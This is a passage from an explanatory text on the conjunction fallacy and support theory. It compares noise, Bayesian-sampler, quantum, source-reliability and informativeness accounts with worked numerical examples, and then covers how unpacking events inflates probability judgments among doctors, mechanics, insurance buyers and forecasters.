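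Relevance may also account for some of the preference for music lessons in the umbrella result, since music lessons are relevant to a conversation about a violinist and umbrellas are not. When Chung, Dorst and Mandelkern (2023), in *The conjunction fallacy*, changed the design to make the added detail relevant without making it more probable or better confirmed, the fallacy became more common.

Schupbach also challenged the confirmation account with three experiments in *Is the conjunction fallacy tied to probabilistic confirmation?* (2012). Some of the problems met all the account's conditions for the fallacy, but people tended not to commit it. Tentori and Crupi replied in *How the conjunction fallacy is tied to probabilistic confirmation* (2012) that the results, properly interpreted, do not undermine their view, and they added new data.

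In *An evaluation of the role of inductive confirmation* (2023), Fisk, Marshall and colleagues asked 80 people to judge five problems and rate how strongly the evidence supported each added detail. For Linda, the violinist and a third person with a description, stronger support went with a higher probability for the detail itself but did not predict who would commit the fallacy. In the two problems without a description, support predicted the fallacy in one statistical analysis and narrowly failed to in another. However, all five details had strong support on average, so the study compared stronger with weaker support rather than support with no support. Fisk and colleagues also note that the confirmation account does not explain how support for the added detail inflates the judged probability of the conjunction.

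### Probability theory plus noise

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, propose that people follow probability theory but make random errors along the way. To judge how likely rain is, a person goes through remembered days and counts the rainy ones. With some small probability d, the person misreads a memory, counting a dry day as rainy or a rainy day as dry. On average, the judgment is

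(1 − d) × P + d × (1 − P) = (1 − 2d) × P + d

The first term covers the true cases that the person counts correctly, and the second the other cases that the person counts by mistake. This noise raises low probabilities, lowers high ones and leaves 50% unchanged.

In the original model, the noise rate d is the same for every claim. The average judgment for "A and B" then cannot exceed the average for A, but individual answers vary, so the conjunction sometimes comes out higher by chance. This can happen at most half the time, but people rate the conjunction higher more often than that in the Linda problem. In their 2016 paper, Costello and Watts therefore give conjunctions more noise, because they argue that deciding whether a case is both A and B takes two decisions and so has more chances for error.

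Suppose A has a true probability of 0.05 and "A and B" has a true probability of 0.045, with noise of 0.10 for A and 0.15 for "A and B". Out of 1,000 memories, the person would on average count:

| | A | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 50 | 45 |
| True cases counted correctly | 45 | 38 |
| Other cases counted by mistake | 95 | 143 |
| Average judgment | 0.14 | 0.18 |

The order reverses even though the underlying probabilities are coherent. Both claims are rare, so mistakes make up most of each count, and the longer claim produces more of them. With noise of 0.10 for both claims, the averages would have been in the right order, at 0.140 for the shorter claim and 0.136 for the longer one. If the person goes through 200 memories for each judgment, the model produces the fallacy about 41% of the time with equal noise and about 88% of the time with extra noise for the longer claim.

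The general condition for a reversal of the averages, where Δd is the extra noise, is

Δd × [1 − 2P(A and B)] > (1 − 2d) × [P(A) − P(A and B)]

The left side is positive only if "A and B" has a true probability below 50%. The right side is small when B is nearly certain to accompany A. Error rates above 50% should therefore be most common when an unlikely claim gains a likely detail. Fisk and Pidgeon's results fit this pattern, with error rates averaging 61% for an unlikely event joined to a likely one, 37% for two likely events and 30% for two unlikely ones. A simulation of the noise model gave 57%, 32% and 31%. But the simulation used whichever true probability for each conjunction best fit the observed error rate, so the match shows only that the model can produce these rates.

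Separate experiments by Zhao, Shah and Osherson also suggest that people's estimates are noisier for conjunctions. People looked at sets of 20 coloured shapes and estimated the chance that a random shape had a single feature, such as being red, or a combination, such as being a red square. The average estimates were typically off by 3 percentage points for single features and 8 for combinations. The noise levels that best fit these answers were 0.05 for single features and 0.09 for combinations. Even the smaller gap that best fits Fisk and Pidgeon's data, 0.05 versus 0.065, would reverse the order in the example, with averages of 0.095 for the single event and 0.104 for the conjunction.

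The model also predicts that errors should cancel in certain sums. Probability theory requires

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

If all judgments are equally noisy, the errors should cancel in the sum P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), giving an average of zero. When Costello and Watts asked 83 people about Irish weather, the sum averaged −0.007. This fits the noise account, but weighted averaging also predicts zero. A finer test favours noise. If "and" and "or" judgments have extra noise, the sum should be slightly positive for pairs of likely events and slightly negative for pairs of unlikely ones. Its sign matched this prediction in 19 of 24 cases.

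The violinist example is harder for the noise model to explain. Owning an umbrella is more probable than giving music lessons, so adding it to "expert mountaineer" lowers the probability less and should produce more errors. *Noisy Probability Judgment, the Conjunction Fallacy, and Rationality* (Crupi and Tentori, 2016) challenges the model on the basis of recent experiments. It adds that people's judgments would still be systematically biased even if noise were the cause.

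If random variation causes the fallacy, people whose answers vary more should commit it more often. Nilsson and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how much people's answers varied and how often they committed the fallacy in the marble experiment, either early on or after more experience. But the experiment had fewer than 30 students, so it could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

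### The Bayesian sampler

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater's 2020 model, the Bayesian sampler, assumes that people count correctly but recall only a few cases and allow for the small sample. Someone who recalls eight days, none of them stormy, should not conclude that storms are impossible. In the model, a person who recalls N cases, k of which fit the claim, judges its probability to be

(k + β) ÷ (N + 2β)

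This is equivalent to adding β imaginary cases that fit and β that do not. With β at 1, no storms in eight days gives a judgment of 1 in 10. The average judgment, as Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, derive it, is

[N ÷ (N + 2β)] × P + β ÷ (N + 2β)

This is the noise formula with d equal to β ÷ (N + 2β). The fallacy appears in the averages if people recall fewer cases for conjunctions. With β at 1, and eight cases recalled for A and five for "A and B", the average judgments in the earlier example are 0.14 for A and 0.175 for "A and B". The two models can therefore predict the same average judgments from different mental processes. In the noise model people make mistakes, while in this one they make a sensible correction that is larger for the longer claim.

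Differences in how much people's answers vary can help distinguish the models. Zhu and Griffiths report that when people judge the same event repeatedly, their answers vary most near 50% and least near 0% and 100%. The Bayesian sampler predicts this pattern, while the original noise model predicts the same variation everywhere. The later noise model is harder to rule out because it assumes people draw a random sample of memories, which also makes answers vary most near 50%. The violinist example counts against both the Bayesian sampler and the noise explanation, because both predict more errors in the umbrella example.

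### Quantum models

Quantum models use the mathematics of quantum physics but don't assume that the brain works like a quantum computer. They represent a person's state of mind as an arrow and each possible answer as a direction. The probability of an answer depends on how closely the arrow lines up with its direction. Considering one question turns the arrow, which changes the probabilities of the answers to the next question.

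Polarising filters follow the same mathematics. The share of polarised light that passes through a filter is the squared cosine of the angle between the light and the filter, so a filter at 75 degrees to the light passes 6.7%. If the light first goes through a filter at 30 degrees, 75% gets through and comes out aligned with that filter, 45 degrees from the second. Half of that light passes the second filter, so 37.5% gets through both. If the filter at 75 degrees stands for "bank teller" and the one at 30 degrees for "feminist", thinking of Linda as a feminist first makes it easier to imagine her as a feminist bank teller.

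In the model that Busemeyer and colleagues proposed in 2011, people consider the more likely part first:

Judged P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A after considering B)

The second factor cannot exceed 1, so the conjunction can be judged more likely than A but never more likely than B. This rules out double errors, in which the conjunction is judged more likely than both. The model also links the conjunction fallacy to the mistake of judging "A or B" less likely than one of its parts. In the 2020 election data, however, Imannezhad and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.03) between people's rates of the two mistakes.

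Costello, Watts and Fisher also compared the quantum model directly with the noise model. They tested sums that should agree with probability theory under the quantum model but deviate from it in a particular pattern under the noise model, and they found that pattern. Tentori and Crupi (2013), in *Why quantum probability does not explain the conjunction fallacy*, argue that existing findings either contradict the quantum approach or give it only limited support.

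Huang and colleagues responded to some of these difficulties with the quantum sequential sampler. In this model, people repeatedly sample from the quantum state and turn the results into a number, and this process adds noise to their answers. The model predicted the election judgments better than the Bayesian sampler in several tests. The noise allows the model to produce double errors but also makes it more flexible, so fewer results could prove it wrong.

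### Comparing the predictions

The models differ in what they predict about the part that the conjunction overtakes, about double errors, and about the probabilities of an event and its negation:

| Explanation | Part overtaken | Double errors | Event and its negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | The part the evidence resembles less | Possible | No prediction |
| Weighted averaging | The less likely part | Only with added noise | No prediction |
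| Confirmation | The part with less support | Not specified | No prediction |
| Probability theory plus noise | Usually the less likely part | Possible but rare | Sum to 1 on average |
| Bayesian sampler | Usually the less likely part | Possible | Sum to 1 on average |
| Early quantum model | Only the less likely part | Impossible | Sum to exactly 1 |
| Quantum sequential sampler | Usually the less likely part | Possible | Can differ from 1 |

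The first column is of limited use for separating the explanations, because a conjunction judged more probable than only one of its parts must be judged more probable than the part the person considered less likely. To separate them, researchers would need a part that is likely but has little support from the evidence. For instance, the confirmation account allows people to judge "O. owns an umbrella and gives music lessons" more probable than "O. owns an umbrella", which averaging and the early quantum model rule out.

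Double errors made up 9% of judgments in Fisk and Pidgeon's experiment, compared with 43% for single errors. Their occurrence is evidence against the early quantum model and against averaging without noise. The 9% rate is also a problem for the noise model, whose simulation produced double errors only 1.5% of the time. The gap was widest for pairs of likely events, where the rate was 19% in the experiment and 3% in the simulation. Double errors were even more common in the election study, but setting the sliders at random would produce them a third of the time, so careless answers could explain many of them.

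Costello and Watts cite earlier research in which people's estimates for an event and its negation added up to about 100% on average, as the noise model and the Bayesian sampler predict. In the election study, Imannezhad and colleagues found that the sum of people's estimates for Trump and Biden winning the same state missed 100% by an average of 25 percentage points. This figure ignores whether each sum was too high or too low. If half the people had given totals of 75% and half had given 125%, the average total would have been exactly 100%. The result therefore contradicts the early quantum model, which has no noise, but not models in which individual answers vary around 100%.

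No single explanation accounts for all of these results. Noise or averaging can explain why people make errors about marbles, where there is no story to mislead them. Neither can explain why a detail about music lessons misleads people more than one about an umbrella, which suggests that a detail's content matters as well as its probability.

### What would reduce the error

If representativeness or confirmation is the cause, the detail itself causes the error, and asking the same question again will not help. People need to separate how well the evidence supports a detail from how probable the whole claim is. If people instead average the probabilities of the parts, the detail still raises the judgment, but only because it is likely, and they need help with the arithmetic. In Nilsson and colleagues' second experiment, people overestimated conjunctions less when they had memory aids showing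 the probabilities of the parts.

In the noise model and the Bayesian sampler, the fallacy is a by-product of how people estimate. Averaging many answers would remove it if the noise were equal for both claims. If conjunctions had extra noise, the averages in the worked example would settle at 0.14 for the single claim and 0.18 for the conjunction, making the wrong order nearly certain. The noise itself would have to fall, and asking for numbers of cases may help. In the weather study, people's answers varied less in 34 of 36 comparisons when the question was about days out of 100. In the Bayesian sampler, recalling more cases would correct the order. With 98 cases for each claim, the averages would be 0.059 for the single claim and 0.054 for the conjunction.

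According to the early quantum model, considering whether Linda is a bank teller before considering whether she is a feminist should prevent the error. This is like putting the 75-degree filter first, so that 6.7% of the light passes that filter and only 3.3% passes both.

Whichever explanation is right, multiplying the estimate for A by an estimate of how likely B is if A is true gives a probability for both that cannot exceed the estimate for A. That product can still be far too high. In the worked example, B is 90% likely if A is true, and the true probability of both is 0.045. With noise of 0.10 in each estimate, the average judgments would be 0.14 for A and 0.82 for B if A is true. Their product is 0.11, more than twice the true probability.

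## When a more detailed claim deserves more belief

Psychologists who explain the conjunction fallacy usually assume that preferring the longer claim is a mistake. Some researchers argue that it is often reasonable, even when everyone understands the wording. They point out that a detailed report can be evidence that its source is reliable, a detailed answer can be more useful than a vague one, and a detail can reveal a way for something to happen. These points are true, but none of them justifies judging "A and B" more probable than A on the same evidence.

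### Details as evidence about a source

People judge a source partly by what it says. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) found that people adjusted their trust in a source according to how expected its claim was. The claims included a nurse's or a drug addict's advice to treat a severe cough with Valium. A detailed report may deserve more belief than a vaguer report from someone else if it makes its source seem more reliable.

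In 2003 the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann turned this argument into a model of the conjunction fallacy, which Jarvstad and Hahn (2009) describe in *Unreliable Sources and the Conjunction Fallacy*. With probability r, a source is reliable and confirms a claim only if it is true. Otherwise the source tosses a coin for each claim to decide whether to confirm it. Bayes' rule then gives

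P(A, after a report of A) = P(A) × [r + ½(1 − r)] ÷ [r × P(A) + ½(1 − r)]

P(A and B, after a report of both) = P(A and B) × [r + ¼(1 − r)] ÷ [r × P(A and B) + ¼(1 − r)]

The second formula has ¼ in place of ½ because an unreliable source has to toss heads twice to confirm both claims.

Suppose that Linda's description gives her a 10% chance of being a bank teller and, independently, an 80% chance of being a feminist. One acquaintance reports that she is a bank teller. Another reports that she is a bank teller and a feminist. Each acquaintance has a 50% chance of being reliable. In 2,000 such cases for each acquaintance, the model gives:

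| | "Bank teller" | "Feminist bank teller" |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from reliable acquaintances, all true | 100 | 80 |
| Reports from unreliable acquaintances | 500 | 250 |
| True reports among those | 50 | 20 |
| Share of all reports that are true | 150 of 600 (25%) | 100 of 330 (30%) |

The detailed report is more credible than the short one because reliable acquaintances give the detailed report four-fifths as often as the short one, while unreliable acquaintances give it only half as often.

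This doesn't break the conjunction rule, because the 25% and the 30% depend on different reports. Someone who has heard one of the reports can use it to judge both claims:

| Report heard | Linda is a bank teller | Linda is a feminist bank teller |
|---|---|---|
| "She is a bank teller" | 25% | 20% |
| "She is a bank teller and a feminist" | 32% | 30% |

"Feminist bank teller" is less probable than "bank teller", whichever report a person has heard. Both claims are more credible after the detailed report than after the short one.

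The detailed report has this advantage only if the detail usually accompanies the event. With these sources, Linda would have to be a feminist in more than about 63% of the cases in which she is a bank teller. For very rare events, the threshold is 60%.

Unreliable sources must also find the longer story harder to produce. If they instead tossed one coin to decide between telling the whole story and saying nothing, 40 of their 500 detailed reports would be true. The detailed report would then be only 21% likely to be true, less than the short one. A liar who picks details because they sound right is more like this second kind of source, so trusting precise-looking statistics is risky for people and language models.

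The fit between several people's reports can support their story in a way that the fit between one author's details cannot. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (2003), Bovens and Hartmann tell a detective story in which one witness reports that the murderer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The fit between these reports supports the story only if the witnesses had no chance to confer and each observed a separate fact. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on legal proof, makes a similar point about two independent witnesses who tell the same unusual story, since two liars would rarely invent the same one.

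The model has done poorly at predicting what people do in experiments. Jarvstad and Hahn gave 60 students in Cardiff a description of Bill, an intelligent but unimaginative man who was good at mathematics. They asked the students to imagine being told each statement and to rate how much they would believe it, which was wording that favoured the model. The model predicts that adding a likely detail to the conjunction will make the fallacy more common and adding an unlikely one will make it rarer. The rates were 60% with a likely detail added, 60% with nothing added and 45% with an unlikely detail added. With 20 students in each group, the difference could be due to chance, and students did not find the supposedly likely detail especially likely. But the model also did no better than a coin toss at identifying who would commit the fallacy. It was right about 30 of the 60 students, while simple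 averaging was right about 37.

In three experiments reported in *Source Reliability and the Conjunction Fallacy* (2011), Jarvstad and Hahn found that people can infer a source's reliability from how likely its statements are, as the model assumes. However, neither extra statements nor more reliable sources changed the rate of the fallacy as the model predicted. Hartmann has since moved to a different explanation. In *Explaining the Conjunction Fallacy* (2024), Trpin and Hartmann treat the effect as a genuine fallacy, though they note that no fallacy occurs when people explicitly take source reliability into account.

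In the original Linda problem, the researchers listed statements for people to rank without claiming that any were true. A student who took the statements as reports would have had both from the same source, and so the same evidence for judging both. The analysts in Istanbul had no report to rely on either, because the researchers only asked them how likely an invasion of Poland and a break in relations were. If an informant in Warsaw had volunteered the same forecast, the mention of an invasion might have suggested inside knowledge, but it would also have been a reason to raise the estimate for a break in relations from any cause.

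### Good guesses

An answer can be certain to be true and still be useless. In one study in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), Yaniv and Foster told people that the United Nations had 159 members in 1987 and asked which of two estimates was better, "140–150" or "50–300". Ninety percent preferred the first, although only the second contains the right answer.

Yaniv and Foster measure an estimate's inaccuracy by dividing the distance between its midpoint and the truth by its width. The narrow estimate scores 1.4 (14 divided by 10), and the wide one scores 0.06 (16 divided by 250). The wide estimate is far more accurate by this measure, so people who preferred the narrow one must also have given weight to informativeness.

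People may make the same trade-off even when the instructions ask only for a probability. In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997), Yaniv and Foster asked 42 general-knowledge questions, such as the height of Mount Everest. One group gave ranges they would feel comfortable giving a friend in conversation. Another group gave ranges they were 95% confident contained the answer. The second group's ranges were not significantly wider, and they contained the answer only 43% of the time. To reach 95%, the typical person would have had to make their ranges 17 times as wide. The second group may have been trying to be informative, but may also have overestimated how much they knew.

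Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, apply this trade-off to the conjunction fallacy. They imagine a student called Latif who is choosing between four law schools, with a 38% chance of going to Yale, 30% to Harvard, 20% to Stanford and 12% to New York University. "Yale" is a natural guess, and so is "Yale or Harvard". "Not Yale" is a strange guess, although it has a 62% chance of being right. Dorst and Mandelkern propose that people rate a guess by

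P(guess) × J^q

where q is the share of possible answers that the guess rules out and J, which is at least 1, is how much the person values informativeness. When J is 1, only probability matters. "Yale or Harvard" is the best guess about Latif when J is between 2.8 and 10.25, and "Yale" is the best guess when J is higher.

In the Linda problem, Linda may or may not be a bank teller and may or may not be a feminist, which gives four possibilities. "Bank teller" rules out two of them and "feminist bank teller" rules out three. If their probabilities are 10% and 8% and J is 10, "bank teller" scores 0.10 × 10^0.5 = 0.32 and "feminist bank teller" scores 0.08 × 10^0.75 = 0.45. With these probabilities, the longer claim is the better guess whenever J is above 2.44. Neither is a good guess, because Linda is much more likely to be a feminist who is not a bank teller, but Dorst and Mandelkern claim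 only that "feminist bank teller" is the better of the two.

The formula predicts more errors when the added detail is more likely. Dorst and Mandelkern cite an experiment by Tentori and Crupi about Mark, who holds some of the 100 tickets in a lottery. The more tickets Mark held, the more often people ranked "Mark is a scientist and will win the lottery" above "Mark is a scientist". The averaging and noise accounts predict this too, so the result is only weak evidence for the guessing account over them.

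*Experimenting With Guesses* (Quillien, 2025) describes a direct test of guessing that gave the account mixed support. People guessed the colour of a ball drawn from a box and could name as many colours as they liked. The account fitted most of the guesses well. But when the box held five balls of one colour, three each of two others and one of a fourth, the account predicted that most people would name two colours, and they mostly named one or three. In *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs* (2023), Skipper keeps the trade-off but argues for a different formula.

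The account has more trouble with forecasts. Dorst and Mandelkern cite the 1982 flood forecasts as support, arguing that a flood caused by a California earthquake is only somewhat less likely than a flood anywhere in North America. But with a J of 10, the longer forecast is the better guess only if such earthquakes would cause more than 56% of floods that drown over 1,000 people. If they would cause one in ten, J would have to be above 10,000 for the longer forecast to be the better guess.

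The people in that study also gave percentages. Dorst and Mandelkern say people make fewer errors when estimating numbers of women because "20 women" is no more informative an answer than "10 women". By the same reasoning, a higher percentage is no more informative than a lower one, so informativeness should not have raised the estimate for the earthquake.

Another objection is that the researchers asked for probabilities and sometimes paid people according to what happened. If Linda has a 10% chance of being a bank teller and an 8% chance of being a feminist bank teller, a bet that pays $10 is worth an average of $1.00 on the first and $0.80 on the second. A bet pays no more for being informative, yet many people chose the conjunction in the Linda bet and in the dice game, where some played for real money.

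Dorst and Mandelkern accept that such bets are mistakes, but reply that "What's most likely?" is an everyday way of asking for a guess, so people have little practice separating a good guess from a probable one. They quote a student who, when Kahneman pointed out her error, shouted, "You just asked for my opinion!" This may explain the mistake, but it doesn't make the longer claim more probable. Moro (2009) reviewed the evidence in *On the nature of the conjunction fallacy* and concluded that it counts against misunderstanding as the main cause.

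A specific guess can still be useful for planning. Someone who guesses that Latif will go to Yale can start looking at flats in New Haven. But the plan is wasted if the guess is wrong, and a more specific guess is more likely to be wrong. Dorst and Mandelkern note that good poker players consider a range of hands an opponent might have instead of guessing the exact one.

### Details that reveal a possibility

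A detail can also reveal a way for something to happen that a person had not considered. Suppose an analyst in 1982 puts the chance of a break in relations between the superpowers at 0.14%, without having considered an invasion of Poland. After reading a scenario about one, the analyst judges that an invasion has a 1% chance and would lead to a break 30% of the time. The estimate for an invasion followed by a break is then 0.3%, and the estimate for a break from any cause should rise by that amount, to 0.44%.

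The scenario rightly tripled the estimate for the broad event, and the narrow event is still less likely than the broad one. So the analysts in Istanbul who read about the invasion may have had good reason to give a higher figure than those who didn't. But anyone who gave 0.47% to an invasion and a break together should have given at least that much to a break from any cause.

Whether the estimate should rise depends on how the person arrived at it. An analyst who listed possible causes and missed one should raise it. But if the analyst counted how often past floods drowned more than 1,000 people, the count already includes floods from causes that didn't come to mind, so a reminder about earthquakes is no reason to change the estimate. A newly discovered cause may also be very unlikely, and one with a one-in-a-million chance adds at most one in a million to the estimate.

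Experiments suggest that people learn from added details. In *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*, Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018) let people learn about the mechanism behind a scenario, and the added detail had less effect. This helps explain why a group that sees only the longer claim may give a higher estimate than a group that sees only the shorter one. It cannot justify ranking the longer claim above the shorter one, because someone who sees both can use what they learned from the detail to judge either claim.

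The same reasoning applies to the separate groups that rated Linda. Adding "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" to "bank teller" raised its rating. Some people may have thought a woman like Linda would never work in a bank until the mention of feminism reminded them that she could do so and keep her politics. That would justify rating "bank teller" higher, but not rating "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above it.

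A detail can also improve an explanation without making it more probable. Trpin and Hartmann imagine telling people that an egg hatched into a chick. They predict that most people would rate "the egg was fertilised and a hen brooded on it" as more probable than "a hen brooded on it", because fertilisation helps explain the chick. But for all practical purposes, a hen's egg must be fertilised to hatch, so the two claims are equally probable.

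### A test for legitimate detail

A detail can justify a higher estimate when it is evidence for the claim rather than just an addition to it. For example, a forecaster might write, "Soviet divisions have massed on the Polish border, they will invade in the spring, and Washington will break off relations." If a reader checks and finds that the divisions are there, that is evidence for both an invasion and a break in relations. The invasion is still a prediction, and it has to come true for the forecast to be right.

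The forecaster's mention of an invasion may also be evidence that one will happen, if the forecaster would have been less likely to mention it without good reason to expect it. This might be true of an informant with access to military plans, but a writer hired to produce a gripping scenario would probably have included an invasion anyway.

Readers should first use what they learned from the details to revise their estimate for the shorter claim, which here is that Washington will break off relations for any reason. Their estimate for the full forecast can then be no higher than the revised estimate.

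## How listing the ways an event could happen changes its judged probability

A break in relations that follows an invasion of Poland is a narrower event than a break in relations from any cause. But "death from heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" covers exactly the same deaths as "death from a natural cause", so the two descriptions should get the same probability. People often give them different probabilities, usually a higher one for the list, although some lists get a lower one.

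Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain this effect by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, compare it to the way a coastline's measured length grows as the map gets more detailed.

### The support formula

In support theory, each description has some amount of support, written s, which is the strength of the evidence for it that a person has in mind. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

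Judged P(A, B) = s(A) ÷ [s(A) + s(B)]

If A₁ and A₂ cannot both happen and together cover every case of A, the theory also says that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

The first inequality means that unpacking a description never lowers its support. A list can remind people of cases they had overlooked and draw their attention to cases they already had in mind. The second inequality means that the parts gain still more support in total when people judge them one at a time. Tversky and Koehler originally treated the support for the list as equal to the total support for its parts judged separately, and Rottenstreich and Tversky relaxed this assumption in 1997.

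Suppose someone estimates how likely it is that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause. "Natural causes" has a support of 70 in this person's mind and "unnatural causes" has 30, so the estimate is 70%. When the question lists heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, they have a support of 40, 30 and 20, which makes 90 in all. The person may also judge each cause separately against "any other cause":

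| Description | Support for it | Support for the alternative | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Heart disease, cancer or other natural causes | 90 | 30 | 75% |
| Heart disease | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Cancer | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Other natural causes | 20 | 80 | 20% |

The three separate estimates add up to 90%, compared with 70% for natural causes as a whole. This is subadditivity, in which the judged probability of a whole is less than the sum of the judged probabilities of its parts. It arises here partly because "any other cause" is a vague alternative. Cancer, other natural causes and unnatural causes have a combined support of 80 when the person considers each by name, but only 60 when the person lumps them together as the alternative to heart disease. In *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, Brenner and Koehler (1999) built their models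 of judgment around this loss of support.

When Tversky and Koehler put such questions to Stanford students, the average estimate for natural causes was 58%, but the separate estimates for heart disease (22%), cancer (18%) and other natural causes (33%) added up to 73%. The average estimate for unnatural causes was 32%, but the separate estimates for accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes added up to 53%. More than 90% of deaths in the United States have natural causes, so adding up the separate estimates gave a more accurate figure for natural deaths but a less accurate one for unnatural deaths.

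### Doctors and unnamed possibilities

Redelmeier and colleagues tested the theory on doctors. They gave 59 junior doctors at Stanford a description of a 22-year-old actress with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half divided 100% probability among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same options plus appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. The first group gave "none of the above" 50% on average. The second group gave an average total of 69% to the three added diseases and "none of the above", which together cover the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above".

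Because each doctor's figures had to add up to 100%, listing extra diagnoses lowered the estimates for the others. The estimate for gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%, although the doctors had learned nothing new about the patient. Unpacking an event's alternatives can therefore lower the event's judged probability, as the formula predicts.

In another test, 52 doctors in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man in hospital with a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the probability of one of four outcomes:

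| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Survives the stay but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Exactly one of these outcomes has to happen, so their probabilities should have added up to 100%. Forgetting the other outcomes is unlikely to explain the excess, since doctors already know that a patient might live for five years. Redelmeier and colleagues attribute it to attention, with each doctor focusing on one span of time and giving too little weight to the rest.

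When 149 medical students in Toronto judged the same case with only two possible outcomes, those asked about survival in hospital gave 78% and those asked about death gave 21%, for a total of 99%. Support theory predicts this, because the formula makes the probabilities of A and B add up to 100% whenever people weigh only those two descriptions. The result also counts against the explanation that the doctors assumed nobody would ask about an outcome unless it was fairly likely, because that assumption should have made the students' estimates too high as well.

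Tversky and Koehler ruled out the same suspicion by leaving each person's question to chance. Each person took the last digit of their phone number and estimated what percentage of American couples have exactly that many children. The average estimates for the digits 0 to 9 added up to 199%.

Random error could produce some of this excess. In Costello and Watts's noise model, with a noise rate of d, the average judgments of n outcomes of which exactly one must happen add up to

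1 + (n − 2) × d

With two outcomes, the total is 100% at any level of noise, which matches the medical students' total. With ten family sizes, a noise rate of 0.12, close to the rates that fitted the conjunction experiments, brings the total to about 199%. The doctors' total of 164% would require a much higher rate of 0.32. Noise is therefore a serious rival explanation for the family size estimates, but it probably doesn't fully explain the heart attack estimates.

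Listing more diagnoses also changed what medical students recommended. Redelmeier and colleagues told 148 students about a woman with lupus, a fever and a headache, and added that many diagnoses were possible. When the text named only sinusitis as an example, 20% recommended a brain scan. When it named four more serious conditions as well, 32% did.

### Fault trees with missing branches

Engineers estimate risks using fault trees, diagrams that sort the ways a system could fail into branches. The last branch is usually "all other problems", which covers whatever the tree leaves out. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people use that branch properly.

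One study used a tree diagram of reasons a car might not start, with branches for the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". People imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Some saw the full tree, and others saw a version without the starting system, ignition and vandalism. Anyone who noticed the gap should have counted all the cases from the missing branches under "all other problems".

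Experienced mechanics who saw the full tree put 44% of failures in "all other problems" and the three branches missing from the pruned tree combined. Those who saw the pruned tree put only 22% in "all other problems". Non-mechanics did worse, putting 14% there when the full-tree answers implied 47%. The mechanics knew that a car can have a faulty ignition, but they failed to allow for it when the diagram did not mention it.

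In the same study, adding more detail to the whole tree, or to some of its branches, changed the estimates only slightly. But when Fischhoff and colleagues split one branch into two, people gave the two halves together more weight than they had given the single branch.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, tried to separate three of the reasons people may ignore missing branches. The missing causes may not come to mind. People may file a missing cause under a branch that is still there, for example by counting some starter problems as battery problems. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. That trust would make the low figure for "all other problems" partly reasonable, since an expert's decision to omit a cause is some evidence that it is rare. Russo and Kolzow concluded that the main threat to accuracy is that causes fail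 to come to mind, and that ambiguous branches can make the problem worse.

Another possibility is that people start by giving every listed option an equal share and then adjust too little. Fox describes evidence for this habit in *The Impact of Extreme Events in Decisions Under Uncertainty*. In the full tree, the three pruned branches and "all other problems" are four of seven options, or 57%. In the pruned tree, "all other problems" is one of four, or 25%. Someone who knew nothing about cars and divided the cases equally would show a large pruning effect without having forgotten anything. The same habit would also explain why splitting a branch in two raised its share.

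### What people pay for insurance

If a list changes how likely an event seems, it should also change what people will pay to insure against it. In *Framing, probability distortions, and insurance decisions*, Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993) asked people to price imaginary insurance policies. People offered more for a policy covering hospital stays caused by "any disease or accident" than others offered for one covering stays "for any reason". The second policy is worth more, because it also covers childbirth.

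They also asked people how much they would pay for $100,000 of life insurance on a flight:

| Cause of death covered | Average offer |
|---|---|
| Any act of terrorism | $14.12 |
| Any mechanical failure unrelated to terrorism | $10.31 |
| Any reason | $12.03 |

The separate policies for terrorism and mechanical failure would together bring in $24.43, twice the price of a policy that covers both and every other cause, so the offers show subadditivity. The offer for terrorism alone was also higher than the offer for any reason. This second result compares a narrower risk with a broader one, rather than two descriptions of the same event, so it resembles the conjunction fallacy. The word "terrorism" is also frightening, which could raise the price people are willing to pay without changing how likely they think an attack is.

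The amounts were hypothetical, but Johnson and colleagues give examples from insurance markets that suggest real buyers behave in similar ways. Fox describes a study that found a similar bias in professional options traders. The traders valued simple games of chance correctly by multiplying each prize by its probability. They apparently priced bets on the future value of familiar stocks the same way, but with subadditive probabilities, so they asked too much for bets on specific outcomes compared with bets on broad ones.

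### Experts who imagine many futures

Organisations often use scenario exercises to make planners consider futures they would otherwise dismiss. Support theory suggests that these exercises also inflate the judged probability of each future, because it gains support as people think of ways it could come about. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this with political experts in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), his book on how well such experts forecast.

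Some of the exercises were about the futures of Canada, where Quebec might have become independent, and of Japan. Experts estimated the probabilities of several broad outcomes, only one of which could happen, and then imagined more specific ways each could come about. Afterwards, their probabilities for the outcomes added up to well over one.

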